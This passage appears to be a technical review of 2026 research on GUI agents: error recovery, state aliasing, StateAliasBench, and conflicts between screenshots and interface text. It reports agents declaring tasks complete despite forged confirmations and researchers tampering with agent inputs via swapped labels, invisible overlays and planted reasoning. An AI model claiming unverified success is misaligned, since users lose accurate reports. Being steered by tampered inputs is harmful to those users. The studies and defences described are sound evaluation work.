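- On successful branches, it finds steps where the agent was likely to go wrong and runs the agent again from there, to discover new mistakes.
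- On failed branches, it locates the mistake, restores the machine to that point, and has an agent try to recover with advice drawn from neighbouring attempts.

Other models then filter out the bad steps, and the remaining steps become training data. An agent that opened the wrong menu therefore practises with that menu on the screen. This method requires a much larger operation than VeriGUI's. RoTS ran up to 120 tasks at a time and used 32 graphics processors just to serve the open models, while VeriGUI's training took about 32 hours on eight.

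The benchmark that accompanies RoTS places an agent in an attempt that has already gone wrong and checks whether its first thought recognises the error. Bu and colleagues used it to compare training sets of 100,000 steps each on the same 7B model. After training on human demonstrations without corrections, the model noticed 15.6% of errors. When a tenth of the steps showed people correcting their own mistakes, it noticed 17.2%. When that tenth showed corrections of agents' mistakes instead, it noticed 26.6%. With a set made entirely by RoTS, it noticed 32.1%.

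People and agents evidently make different mistakes, and examples of human mistakes don't transfer well to agents. This is a reason to expect VeriGUI's examples of failures to transfer less well too, since GPT-4o made them up.

The RoTS model did best when corrections made up 10% of its training data, compared with VeriGUI's 30%. At 30%, it did worse on OSWorld than with no corrections. Training can make an agent reconsider too often, and the full-sized RoTS models sometimes wasted steps this way.

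The same benchmark measures noticing an error separately from fixing it. GPT-5.1 noticed 33.9% of errors and completed 16.5% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake. When Jedi, a model specialised in locating things on the screen, did the clicking, GPT-5.1 noticed about as many errors (34.6%) but completed 44.2% of tasks. Poor aim therefore greatly lowered GPT-5.1's completion rate, as it probably did in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 noticed so few errors. Qwen3-VL-Plus noticed 65.4%, more than the best RoTS model, which noticed 58.8%.

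An agent can also make this check without special training. *AnchorGUI* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has an ordinary model predict the effect of each action, then shows it the screens from before and after and asks what changed. If the result doesn't match the prediction, the agent keeps the screenshot for the next two steps as evidence of what went wrong. Otherwise it keeps only a short text. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this agent completed 57.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, more than twice VeriGUI-7B's score. The underlying model is newer, so the gap can't be attributed to the method, but it suggests that using a better general model may help more than specially training an older one.

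### Strong models on a misleading page

Models from the first half of 2026 still repeat actions that achieve nothing, and still believe an action worked when it only appeared to. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on websites they had altered so that the usual way of doing a task went wrong but a competent person could still finish it.

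Three of these agents saw only screenshots, and two of those failed mostly by looping. Among the failures that Yin and colleagues classified, 72% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 included at least five identical actions in a row. VeriGUI is meant to fix this behaviour, so it addresses a real problem even if its account of the causes is too simple.

The other six agents read the page's structure as text, and they rarely got stuck. In 75% of their classified failures, they declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Many of these failures came from one alteration, in which the website returned a fake success message but left the server's records unchanged. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the fake confirmation, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on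 the unaltered site.

In 504 runs with forged confirmations, the six agents failed 70% of the time. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, because the agents failed 28% to 67% of all tasks on unaltered sites. Still, VeriGUI's check could not have caught the forged confirmation of the product return, because an agent that submits a return predicts a confirmation and then sees one.

Some models report their results more carefully than others. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how interface design affects LLM agents, tested interfaces that let the agent check an action's result. When an action had only partly worked and the response overstated its success, correct final claims rose by 52 percentage points with the check, though this figure comes from only 27 pairs of runs. In the study's main test of such checks, the GPT model gained nothing because it already avoided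 claiming success without good evidence.

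## What can a screenshot not settle?

A forged confirmation page fools an agent because it looks the same as a genuine one. Sharper vision would not help, since the difference is in the server's records. This is a case of state aliasing, in which two hidden states produce the same observation but the same next action has different results in each. Liu and colleagues prove that no model can distinguish such states from the current screen alone. They also measure how much of the missing information a model can recover from what happened earlier.

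The problem is much older than GUI agents. A 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "perceptual aliasing" or "hidden state" and gives the example of an agent going from an office to a printer. Two places on the route look like "hall" but require different moves. An agent that makes the same move whenever it sees "hall" needs, on average, an infinite number of steps to reach the printer.

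### One input, one prediction

Suppose a phone shows a blank note and the next action is a tap on Paste. The clipboard holds either "alpha" or "beta", and nothing on the screen shows which. In this field, a world model predicts the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action. An agent can use one to preview the result of an action before performing it. World models can also stand in for real phones in training. This is useful because, as *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, real devices are hard to reset and recordings can't show the result of an action nobody took.

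The model's prediction depends only on the screen and the action. Whether the clipboard holds "alpha" or "beta", the screen shows the same blank note and the action is the same tap, so the model makes the same prediction. After the tap, the note will contain "alpha" in one case and "beta" in the other, so the prediction is wrong in at least one of them. This is true regardless of the model's size, training or ability to read the screen.

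A model can assign a probability to each possible result instead of predicting just one, but some error remains. Liu and colleagues measure this error with logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the model gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

Let P_A and P_B be the true probabilities of the possible next screens in hidden states A and B, and let π_A and π_B be the probabilities of those two states. The model has to use a single set of predictions, q, for both. Compared with a model that knows the hidden state, its average extra loss is

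π_A D(P_A‖q) + π_B D(P_B‖q)

where D(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting q when the results follow P. Now let M = π_A P_A + π_B P_B, the mixture of the two. For any q, the extra loss equals

π_A D(P_A‖M) + π_B D(P_B‖M) + D(M‖q)

D(M‖q) is never negative and is zero when q = M, so the model does best by predicting the mixture. The rest of the expression, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the loss the model cannot avoid. It is zero only if P_A and P_B are the same.

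If "alpha" and "beta" are equally likely, M gives each a probability of one half. Whichever word appears, M loses log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. Any other prediction loses more on average. A model that gives "alpha" a probability of 0.9 loses 0.15 bits if "alpha" appears and 3.32 bits if "beta" does, an average of 1.74.

The unavoidable loss depends on the odds of what the clipboard holds and on the agent's next action. If the clipboard holds "alpha" nine times in ten, the loss falls to 0.47 bits. If it could hold any of a thousand equally likely phone numbers, the loss rises to about 10 bits. If the agent is about to scroll rather than paste, the loss is zero, because the clipboard doesn't affect what appears.

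In *ScreenSearch*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) set up almost exactly this case in the text editor Notepad. They reset Notepad to the same visible screen with either "alpha" or "beta" on the clipboard, pasted, and scored how much the result varied, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly split). Over 20 trials, the score was 1 when they pooled the results from both clipboards and 0 for either clipboard alone.

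In ten further trials, they delayed the clipboard update, so the result depended on timing. The score was 0.97, although the set-up was the same every time. So if an agent gets different results from the same screen, its notes may be missing a fact, or it may have acted before the software was ready.

### What better vision can fix

Some screens look the same at first glance but differ in small details. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) notes that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by a single character in the title bar. Better vision would help models notice such differences, and they have room to improve. On the benchmark, the best model correctly ordered three screenshots from one desktop session in 65% of cases.

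When the clipboard's contents appear nowhere on the screen, better vision can't help an agent identify them. The agent has to get them from its history, from a probe action such as pasting the text and then undoing the paste, or from the interface's text structure, if that is accurate and records them.

A screenshot also may not show whether a task was completed correctly. In a case from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to write a price from a receipt into a new document on the desktop. A model that saw only the first and last screens scored the attempt 0.55, for partial success, while an agent that could inspect the computer gave it full marks.

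### Pairs of histories that end at the same screen

The 800 pairs of Android histories that Liu and colleagues recorded make up StateAliasBench, a benchmark that tests world models on state aliasing. It has 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state, and the table gives one example of each.

| Hidden state | How the two histories differ | Shared next action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Both copy a file, but only one then deletes the original | Open the original folder | The file is gone, or still there |
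| Clipboard | Each copies a different line from the same page | Paste | One line appears, or the other |
| Ordered lists | Each drags songs to different places in the same queue | Open the queue | The songs are in different orders |
| Timers | Both pause a timer, then one resumes it and the other restarts it from the full time | Wait, then check the notifications | The timer has gone off, or is still running |

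Two screens can look identical to a person and still differ in a few pixels that might reveal the hidden state. Liu and colleagues therefore compared hashes of the complete inputs after each world model's own preprocessing. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change at all. The inputs matched in all 800 pairs for each of the three models they tested. For long waits, they moved the phone's clock forward by the same amount in both histories. They took the true hidden state from the device's own records, which they withheld from the models during testing.

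The main score counts a pair only if the model predicts both results correctly. A model that sees only the screen and the action makes the same prediction twice, but the correct results differ, so it must score 0%. All three models scored 0%, which confirms that the inputs matched but doesn't show that the models are bad. Even a model that picked at random between the two correct results would get both right in at most a quarter of the pairs.

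On single predictions, a model with no access to the hidden state could in principle be right half the time, but these three models were right in only 3% to 15% of cases. They were never right about the clipboard, because their input didn't include the text to be pasted. In one case, Code2World-8B filled the note with unrelated text it had generated.

The next table shows how often each model got both results right when it received more information. Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B write the next screen as web-page code, and MobileWorld-TEXT-8B describes it in words. Mobile-Agent-v2 is an existing phone agent that keeps notes in memory on its progress and on content the task needs.

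| Information added to the screen and action | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B | MobileWorld-TEXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The full history | 15.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Hidden state inferred from Mobile-Agent-v2's notes | 35.4% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Hidden state inferred by a trained estimator | 77.4% | 76.1% | 59.6% |
| The true hidden state | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The full history contains everything needed to tell the two cases apart, but the models made little use of it, perhaps because their developers had trained them on single steps. Liu and colleagues separate the loss due to information missing from the input from the loss due to poor use of the information that is there. Supplying the history removes only the first kind of loss. Even when given the true state, the models got 11% to 30% of pairs wrong.

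### Working out the present from the past

Liu and colleagues also scored the inferred hidden states directly, before any world model used them. They counted an answer as exact only if every part was correct, such as the complete order of a playlist.

| Evidence and reader | Exact | Exact for both histories in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, Qwen3-VL-8B with a prompt | 24.6% | 17.8% |
| Notes in the style of the phone agent MemGUI, same reader | 34.2% | 20.1% |
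| Mobile-Agent-v2's notes, same reader | 42.5% | 27.0% |
| Full history, Qwen3.5-2B before training | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| Full history, Qwen3.5-2B after training | 88.6% | 84.9% |

The reader did better with Mobile-Agent-v2's notes than with the full record they came from. The largest gain was on the clipboard, where its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 72.5%. The notes are meant to keep content like copied text. The reader was right about timers in only 23% of cases, because it had to combine several events and do some arithmetic.

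The trained estimator is a quarter of the size of the prompted reader, so its advantage comes from training. None of its 2,538 training examples shared a history with the test, but they covered the same four kinds of hidden state as the test.

What it learned carried over to some extent. It was right in 79.8% of cases when the test moved to different apps, for example from Android's file manager to the text editor Markor, and in 85.3% with longer histories. It got both histories right in nine of the ten extra cases, which covered matters such as permissions and navigation.

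Training an agent to finish tasks did not make its notes a more accurate record of the current state. Liu and colleagues tested a version of MemGUI that its developers had trained to operate phones and keep notes. The reader recovered the exact state from its notes in 31.6% of cases, compared with 32.0% from the notes of the same model without that training. After further training on notes about the current state, the figure rose to 52.3%. Notes that help an agent decide what to do next can evidently still be a poor record of the current state.

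### Remembering what happened to the wrong file

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the readers could identify which file an operation had affected. They used 100 pairs of file histories, each with a target file and a decoy. Both histories in a pair contained the same operations with the same outcomes, for instance one completed copy and one cancelled copy. The agent copied the target in one history and the decoy in the other. A reader that records only that one copy succeeded and one didn't cannot tell these histories apart.

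With the full history, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer for both histories in 58 of the 100 pairs and got both right in one pair. With notes from three memory systems, it gave the same answer in 50 to 59 pairs and got both right in at most two.

Taken one at a time, between 25 and 46 of the 200 answers were right. Each answer has two yes-or-no parts, whether the target is in its original folder and whether it is at the destination, so random guessing would get about 50 right. Scores below that suggest the reader was doing something worse than losing track of the target. It was probably often reporting what happened to the decoy as if it had happened to the target.

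Better notes would not have been enough, as the earlier case of the cancelled copy suggested. Even when MemGUI-style notes recorded what had happened to both files, the reader was wrong in 81 of 105 cases. A note that the agent cancelled a copy only stores the event. To conclude that the file is not at the destination, the reader still has to match the event to the right file and work out its consequences.

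Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They studied the internals of language models that had read short texts about objects going into and out of numbered boxes. When asked about a box, the models gathered the relevant mentions all at once, rather than keeping an up-to-date account of all the boxes as they read. To handle a removal, they tagged the object's name for suppression in general, without properly tying the tag to the box the object had left.

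If a model works this way, a deletion in one folder could easily affect its answer about another. This is only a guess about GUI agents, since Tang and colleagues studied older models that answered without reasoning first.

Reasoning seems to make a large difference. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The prompt always included the full history, so the agent could work out each lock's state by counting the switches.

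When Qwen3-8B gave commands without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Without reasoning, it also tended to report the last value it had seen in writing, even after a switch had reversed that value, and its answers about those files were worse than chance.

Old notes could mislead the agent here. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later switch locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases if it still had its notes and in 10 if it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

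Giving the model the correct state was also not enough to prevent errors. On a set of saved histories, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's lock status just before its command. Without reasoning, the model still targeted a locked file in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% without the table and 6% when it reasoned for itself.

These results make the 24.6% in Liu and colleagues' test look less like a fixed limit. Their prompted reader used the "Instruct" version of its model, not the version trained to reason at length. A larger model that reasoned through the history file by file would probably do much better, but they didn't test one.

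### A small gain on ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues then tested whether recovering hidden state helps an agent complete the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld. When the agent uses the world model, Code2World-8B, it proposes three actions, the world model predicts the screen each would lead to, and a selector picks one of the actions. In the version with state recovery, a model first judges whether the task may involve one of the four kinds of hidden state. If so, the trained estimator infers the state, and Code2World-8B uses that state to predict the screens.

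| Agent | Alone | With the world model | With the world model and state recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% |

State recovery probably produces a real but small gain. Averaged over three runs, it added 2.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B, or two to three more tasks per run, with none lost. A difference this small could be chance in a single run, and the three runs may not be independent confirmations, because without state recovery each agent completed exactly the same number of tasks every time.

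One of the rescued tasks was to delete q2a8_banana.mp3. In both versions, the agent deleted a file with a similar name and then considered searching for the target. Without state recovery, the predicted search results omitted the target, and the agent later declared the task complete. With state recovery, the estimator inferred that the target still existed, the predicted results included it, and the agent went on to delete the right file.

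The large improvement on StateAliasBench shrinks to a few tasks here, partly because many ordinary tasks don't depend on a hidden fact, as every StateAliasBench pair does. Also, neither the agent nor the selector receives the recovered state, so it can help only if it changes a predicted screen and the selector detects the change. Many failures also have other causes, such as misreading the screen or missing a tap target.

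World models have other weaknesses. Fu and colleagues examined 200 failed simulations of phone use, generated by GPT-5.5 and an image model, GPT Image 2. About a quarter failed mainly because the simulation did not preserve something, such as text the agent had typed or an item it had saved. In 42%, the model lacked information about how the app behaves, and in 33%, a small early error grew as the simulation went on.

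### An agent can look, but a world model cannot

StateAliasBench measures how well world models predict screens using only the information they have. An agent can also act to get more information, and the one in the banana case could have run the search. A score of 0% on the benchmark therefore means that an agent can't settle the question from the current screenshot alone, though it might still succeed at the task by using its history or doing something to find out.

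The estimator also had help that an agent wouldn't normally get, because each query specified which facts to report, such as whether a certain file was in each of two folders. During a task, an agent first has to realise that the clipboard or a timer matters. On AndroidWorld, a model chose from four ready-made query templates, and in the ten extra cases, a GPT-based agent wrote the query. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would think of the right question unprompted.

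The prompted models were small, and the evidence on larger models comes from a different kind of test. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 simulate a phone by writing each new screen as code. They scored, from 0 to 100, how well the simulation preserved facts relevant to the task. Adding up to three earlier steps to the input raised GPT-5.5's score from 35.9 to 59.5 and Claude's from 46.9 to 65.0.

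Larger models also use history, though they still lose a good deal. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own simulations. The share of a recorded action sequence that the simulation could support before breaking down barely changed, rising from 14.7% to 15.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 13.1% to 16.4% for Claude.

An agent that can look for information may still fail to look in the right place. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 long desktop tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in its June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6%. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to find or keep track of information missing from the instructions, such as an employee's details in an old expense report. This category is broader than state aliasing, because much of the information was visible once the agent opened the right document.

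An agent's history can also fail to reveal hidden state. StateAliasBench guarantees that each recorded history contains the evidence for the hidden state, because the agent's own actions produced that state. But when a friend's phone number passes to someone else, or another program overwrites the clipboard, the agent's history is the same as if nothing had happened. The proof about screens then applies to histories too, because the same history leads to the same answer, which is wrong in one of the two cases. The agent can tell the two cases apart only by making a new observation.

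## Which should an agent believe when the screenshot and the interface's text description disagree?

Many agents receive both a screenshot and a text description of the interface. The two come from different parts of the software, often at slightly different moments, and they sometimes differ on something visible on the screen, such as a button's label or a price.

Some text descriptions have gaps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) explains that a program that draws its own content may expose no elements for it, and that a long list may include only the rows already on display. In one collection of interface data, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, according to *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026). A gap leaves the agent with only one view, but a conflict is worse because the agent has to choose which view to believe.

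*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind VeriGUI) studies which source agents believe when the screenshot and the text description disagree. It cites a hand-checked set of Android screens in which 10.6% of the entries in the text descriptions matched nothing valid on the screen. The descriptions of 37.4% of the screens had at least one such "ghost" entry.

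### Changing the text and leaving the picture alone

In the study's main example, a screenshot of a real web page shows a control labeled "Reservations". The researchers kept the screenshot but changed the control's label in the interface's text description to "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page. The model then had to choose which of the two was the control's text.

Each model answered the same question under several conditions, of which three matter most:

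- with the screenshot alone, to check that it could read the label;
- with the screenshot and the true structure;
- with the same screenshot and the altered structure.

The last two differ only in structure, so any change in the answer must come from the structure. The main set has 120 such cases from web pages. The right answer is always the value visible on the screen, and a program scores the answers by exact match.

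The headline measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap. Let C be the set of cases that the model gets right from the screenshot alone. The gap is the share of C in which the model switches to the false value once it also has the altered structure:

gap = (cases in C answered with the structure's value) / (cases in C)

Here are ten invented cases.

| Cases | Answer from the screenshot alone | Answer with the altered structure |
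|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | The value on the screen |
| 5 to 8 | Right | The value in the structure |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | The value in the structure |

The model read the screen correctly in eight of the ten cases but followed the structure instead in four of those eight, so the gap is 4/8 = 0.5. It also followed the structure in the other two cases, but the measure excludes them because the model could not read the screen.

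The next table gives the results for seven models, with two further tests that covered only the open models.

| Model | Right from the screenshot alone | Perception-Fusion Gap | Follows an outdated snapshot | Reports a ghost element as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 0.30 | 38% | 99% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 0.45 | 45% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 0.51 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 0.57 | – | – |
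| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 0.71 | 76% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 0.75 | 88% | 94% |

All seven models could read the labels but often abandoned a correct reading. With only two options, some of the correct readings must have been lucky guesses. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues showed the four open models only a tight crop of the control. The models were 91% to 93% accurate. Recalculating the gap using only the cases each model got right from the crop changed it by at most 0.06, so guessing can't account for gaps of this size.

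### Outdated snapshots from live websites

Altered labels are artificial, so the researchers also collected conflicts from live websites that they had not edited. A crawler visited 38 sites, saved each page's structure, waited for a fixed time, and then took a screenshot. By then, clocks, counters and price tickers had changed. After two annotators checked what the screenshots showed, 42 usable cases from 11 sites remained. The four open models gave the outdated value from the saved structure in 38% to 88% of them. These rates are rough because there were so few cases, and the lower bounds of their 95% confidence intervals range from 25% to 75%.

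The crawler also found a second kind of disagreement, where the structure contains a description of an element, such as a tooltip, that is worded differently from the visible text. The models followed these descriptions at most 8% of the time. They could evidently ignore text that served another purpose, but were misled when the text looked like a plausible value of the thing in question.

The test shows that an observation can already be inconsistent when the agent receives it, before the delay between looking and clicking begins. Because the researchers set the waiting time, the test doesn't show how often an agent in ordinary use gets an outdated structure.

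Results for the ghost elements were more mixed. On 114 elements that two people agreed were absent from the screen, three models usually reported that the element was visible, but Qwen3-VL-30B did so only 19% of the time. This model was also among the worst on web text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem won't go away just because a new generation of models arrives. They base this on a comparison between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B, which is weak evidence because the two differ in generation and design as well as size. OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one, with GPT-5.4 following the altered structure in 55% of the web cases and GPT-4o in 72%.

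### One copied value

To find the cause, the researchers took the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the structure, blanked out the model's internal input for only the words of the false value, and asked again. The answer went back to the value on the screen in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same number of random words from the structure. The corresponding figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3.

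So the information from the picture was still there, but a single copied value had outweighed it. The experiment doesn't explain the remaining cases, and on a set of desktop icons, deleting the value changed only 5% of the answers.

Outweighing the picture isn't necessarily foolish. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models a question with a picture that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They found that a simple sum predicted the choice fairly well:

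s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours the text's answer over the picture's, and π₀ is the model's leaning before it receives either source. e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the picture, measured by giving the model one source at a time. e_V is negative when the picture favours its own answer. The weights β_T and β_V show how heavily the model counts each source when it has both.

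For every model and every kind of picture, clean text provided evidence 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as a clean picture did. A passage states the answer, while the model has to work it out from a picture. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds of the weight it gave pictures. But on real-world scenes, text contributed nearly twice as much to its choice because the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. On images of documents, text and pictures contributed about equally. If GUI agents work the same way, they may follow the interface's text description because an exact string is easy evidence to use, rather than because they give text more weight.

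The answer may also depend on what the model thinks it has to report. The prompt in the main experiment did not name either source as the authority. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Just putting the image before the structure cut the share of answers that followed the structure from 55% to 24%.

Two human experts saw the screenshot and the altered structure for 120 cases and followed the structure in 3% of them. But their task is described as picking the on-screen value, and they could also answer "cannot tell". If their instructions did specify the screen as the source, they should be compared with GPT-5.4 under the explicit prompt, and most of the difference between the experts and the model disappears.

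Telling a model to distrust text that contradicts an image doesn't always correct its belief. In an experiment from *ToolGate* (2026), an agent was shown a photograph of an object and a false text report that no such object had been detected. The probability it gave to the object being visible fell to 0.14. With the instruction, the probability rose only to 0.46.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the GUI experiment on models later than GPT-5.4, and much stronger ones have come out since. The nearest evidence comes from *Which Source Wins?* (2026), in which Ghosh, Gupta and Wang tested models including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash on conflicting pictures and texts. They blurred the picture or garbled the text and measured how far each model shifted towards the source that was still clear. When a chart contradicted a written report, those two models shifted more if the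 chart was blurred than if the report was garbled. When a sum printed in an image conflicted with one given as text, GPT-5.6-Luna and most of the six smaller models shifted more if the text was garbled.

These results count against a fixed preference for text. However, the study measured a change in reliance, not which source prevails when both are clear, and it did not use interfaces.

Reasoning before answering may not fix the problem either. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) planted a false statement about an image at the start of a model's reasoning. Qwen3.5-35B, which could read the image correctly without the planted statement, accepted it in well over a third of cases. An agent that copies an outdated value into its notes may therefore keep trusting that value even when the screen contradicts it.

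### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

Agents often use the text description to act as well as to read the interface. Playwright is a widely used tool for controlling browsers. Its documentation page *Snapshots* describes a numbered list of page elements from which the agent names the one to click. The companion page, *Screenshots*, describes screenshots as "for looking at, not for acting on".

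Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement in AndroidWorld and MiniWoB++. The agent had a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, each with its text and position. It had to click the element with a certain label by giving its number. In the conflict version, the researchers swapped the text of the target and another element in the list. Suppose the Send and Cancel buttons are entries 3 and 4. After the swap, entry 4 has the text "Send" but the position of Cancel. To click the real Send button, the agent has to find it in the screenshot and match its position to entry 3.

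With false text swapped in, three open models clicked the element that the text pointed to in 80% to 100% of cases, and chose wrongly in 91% to 100%. Without the swap, they were wrong in at most 5%. When the researchers performed 36 of the wrong taps on an Android emulator, 25 led to a different page from the one the correct tap opened.

In a similar test of 120 web cases, GPT-5.4 clicked a wrong element 65% of the time when its stated belief followed the text description and 26% of the time when its belief followed the screenshot. In all other cases it reported that it couldn't find the target, so it never clicked the right element, even when its belief was correct.

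How the agent has to express its action makes a large difference. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 256 Android cases, with the same screens throughout. For the last column, the researchers added a list entry for an element that was not on the screen and asked the agent to act on it.

| How the agent names its target | Errors without a conflict | Follows the false text | Errors with a conflict | Acts on the non-existent element |
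|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% | 84% |
| Element ID | 12% | 64% | 84% | 94% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

When the model clicked by coordinates, the false text mostly did not mislead it, but it missed its target in 43% of cases even when nothing was wrong. It also clicked on the non-existent element 84% of the time, presumably by copying the position from the list.

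Poor aim is partly a weakness of this model. Two models trained to point at things on a screen, UGround and Aguvis, followed the false text in at most 7% of cases. Their error rates under conflict were 5% and 11% on the web tasks, and 36% and 20% on Android. General models' aim has improved too. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models operate 2,910 small web controls without planted conflicts. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% when it could name elements from an accessibility tree and 48.9% when it had only a screenshot and coordinates. GPT-5.4 completed 81.5% with the tree and 83.8% with coordinates, so for a model like that, clicking by coordinates does not lower the completion rate on average.

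A click at screen coordinates may land on a different element from the one visible in the screenshot. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents on pages with a transparent layer over the visible content, like the invisible adverts that intercept clicks. An agent that looks only at the screenshot can't see this layer. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a case in which a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page. An agent given screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. An agent given the accessibility tree didn't realise that the dialog blocked the page, and kept trying to use the controls behind it.

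### What one wrong first step does to a short task

A single wrong click would matter little if the agent noticed and corrected it. To test whether agents do this, Zhang and colleagues ran the same three open models on 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. They swapped the text at the first step only and showed the agent accurate information after that.

The models succeeded in 77% to 86% of episodes without any swap, but in only 21% to 29% with the swap at the first step. When the agent followed the false text at the first step, it recovered in 41% to 63% of episodes that normally take one click, but in at most 3% of those that normally take two or more.

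The 3% probably depends as much on the tasks as on the agents. Nearly half the episodes consist of clicking buttons in a set order, and clicking the wrong one first may be impossible to correct. Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as committing to a branch with no way back. The paper doesn't separate episodes the agent could still have saved from those it couldn't, so the figure doesn't measure how well agents recover when recovery is possible. Desktop software usually has an undo command or a Back button, but agents recover poorly there too.

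### Three defences

The same study compared an undefended agent with three defended versions on identical cases:

- The first has an instruction to trust the screenshot over the structure.
- The second makes a certificate check before acting. It crops the chosen element out of the screenshot, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and refuses to click if it doesn't.
- The third has a "consistency gate". It makes the same check, but if the check fails, it searches the other elements on the screen for one whose picture does match, and clicks that.

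The ranges below cover four open models on MiniWoB++ with swapped text.

| Version | Clicks the element with the false text | Fails the task | Refuses to act | Extra model queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% | 1.8–2.0 |

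The instruction did not help here, although a similar one had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap. The models tested here are weaker, but the main reason is probably the action format. An agent that must answer with a number from the list goes back to the false text to find it, whatever the agent believes about the screen.

The certificate check prevented most wrong clicks, but the agent completed no more tasks because it refused to act instead. That trade is worth making before a payment but not before opening a menu. The check also led the agent to refuse some correct actions, and on Android the error rate when the screenshot and text agreed rose to as much as 48%. The check is based on *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026), in which a separate program permits a sensitive action only if evidence from the page supports each fact the action depends on. That full system allowed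 no unsafe actions in 200 test tasks. The version in the comparison is simpler because the model itself inspects a single crop of the screenshot.

Only the gate reduced both wrong clicks and failed tasks, but it still failed more than half the web tasks. It did worse on crowded Android screens, where it failed 68% to 94% of tasks and needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action. Its crops also rely on the positions in the structure, so it can't help if those positions are wrong.

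UGround failed only 5% of the time on the same web cases. The comparison of defences didn't include UGround, but for swapped text it may be better to let a model that is good at pointing choose where to click, and to reserve the crop check for actions that are hard to undo. *Probe to Act* (2026) takes a related approach for browsers, matching the page's structure to the pixels during each decision so that the agent can verify its candidates before it acts.

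### When the screen is wrong

All these error rates depend on treating the screen as correct. This is well justified for the outdated snapshots, because the screenshot was newer. For the altered labels it is more of a convention, because the model had no sign that anyone had tampered with the structure, and in most software the structure does hold the exact text.

The researchers tested the opposite situation by blurring the control until two of the models did little better than guessing, with 54% and 59% correct. Adding a correct text description raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%. When the description was false, they repeated the false value in 84% and 92% of cases. Relying on the text is sensible when the screenshot is unreadable, and an agent that always trusted the screenshot over the text would lose this benefit.

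A clear screenshot can also be out of date. A user of the code editor Cursor reported on its forum that the editor's browser tool kept returning old screenshots while the page structure it returned was current. The user's test was weak evidence because the page alternated between two states every three seconds. Fresh screenshots of the same state would have been identical, and the page could have changed between the capture of the screenshot and the capture of the structure. But Cursor's reply confirmed the fault and advised trusting the structure when checking the page's state. An agent that always believed the screenshot would have been wrong every time this fault occurred.

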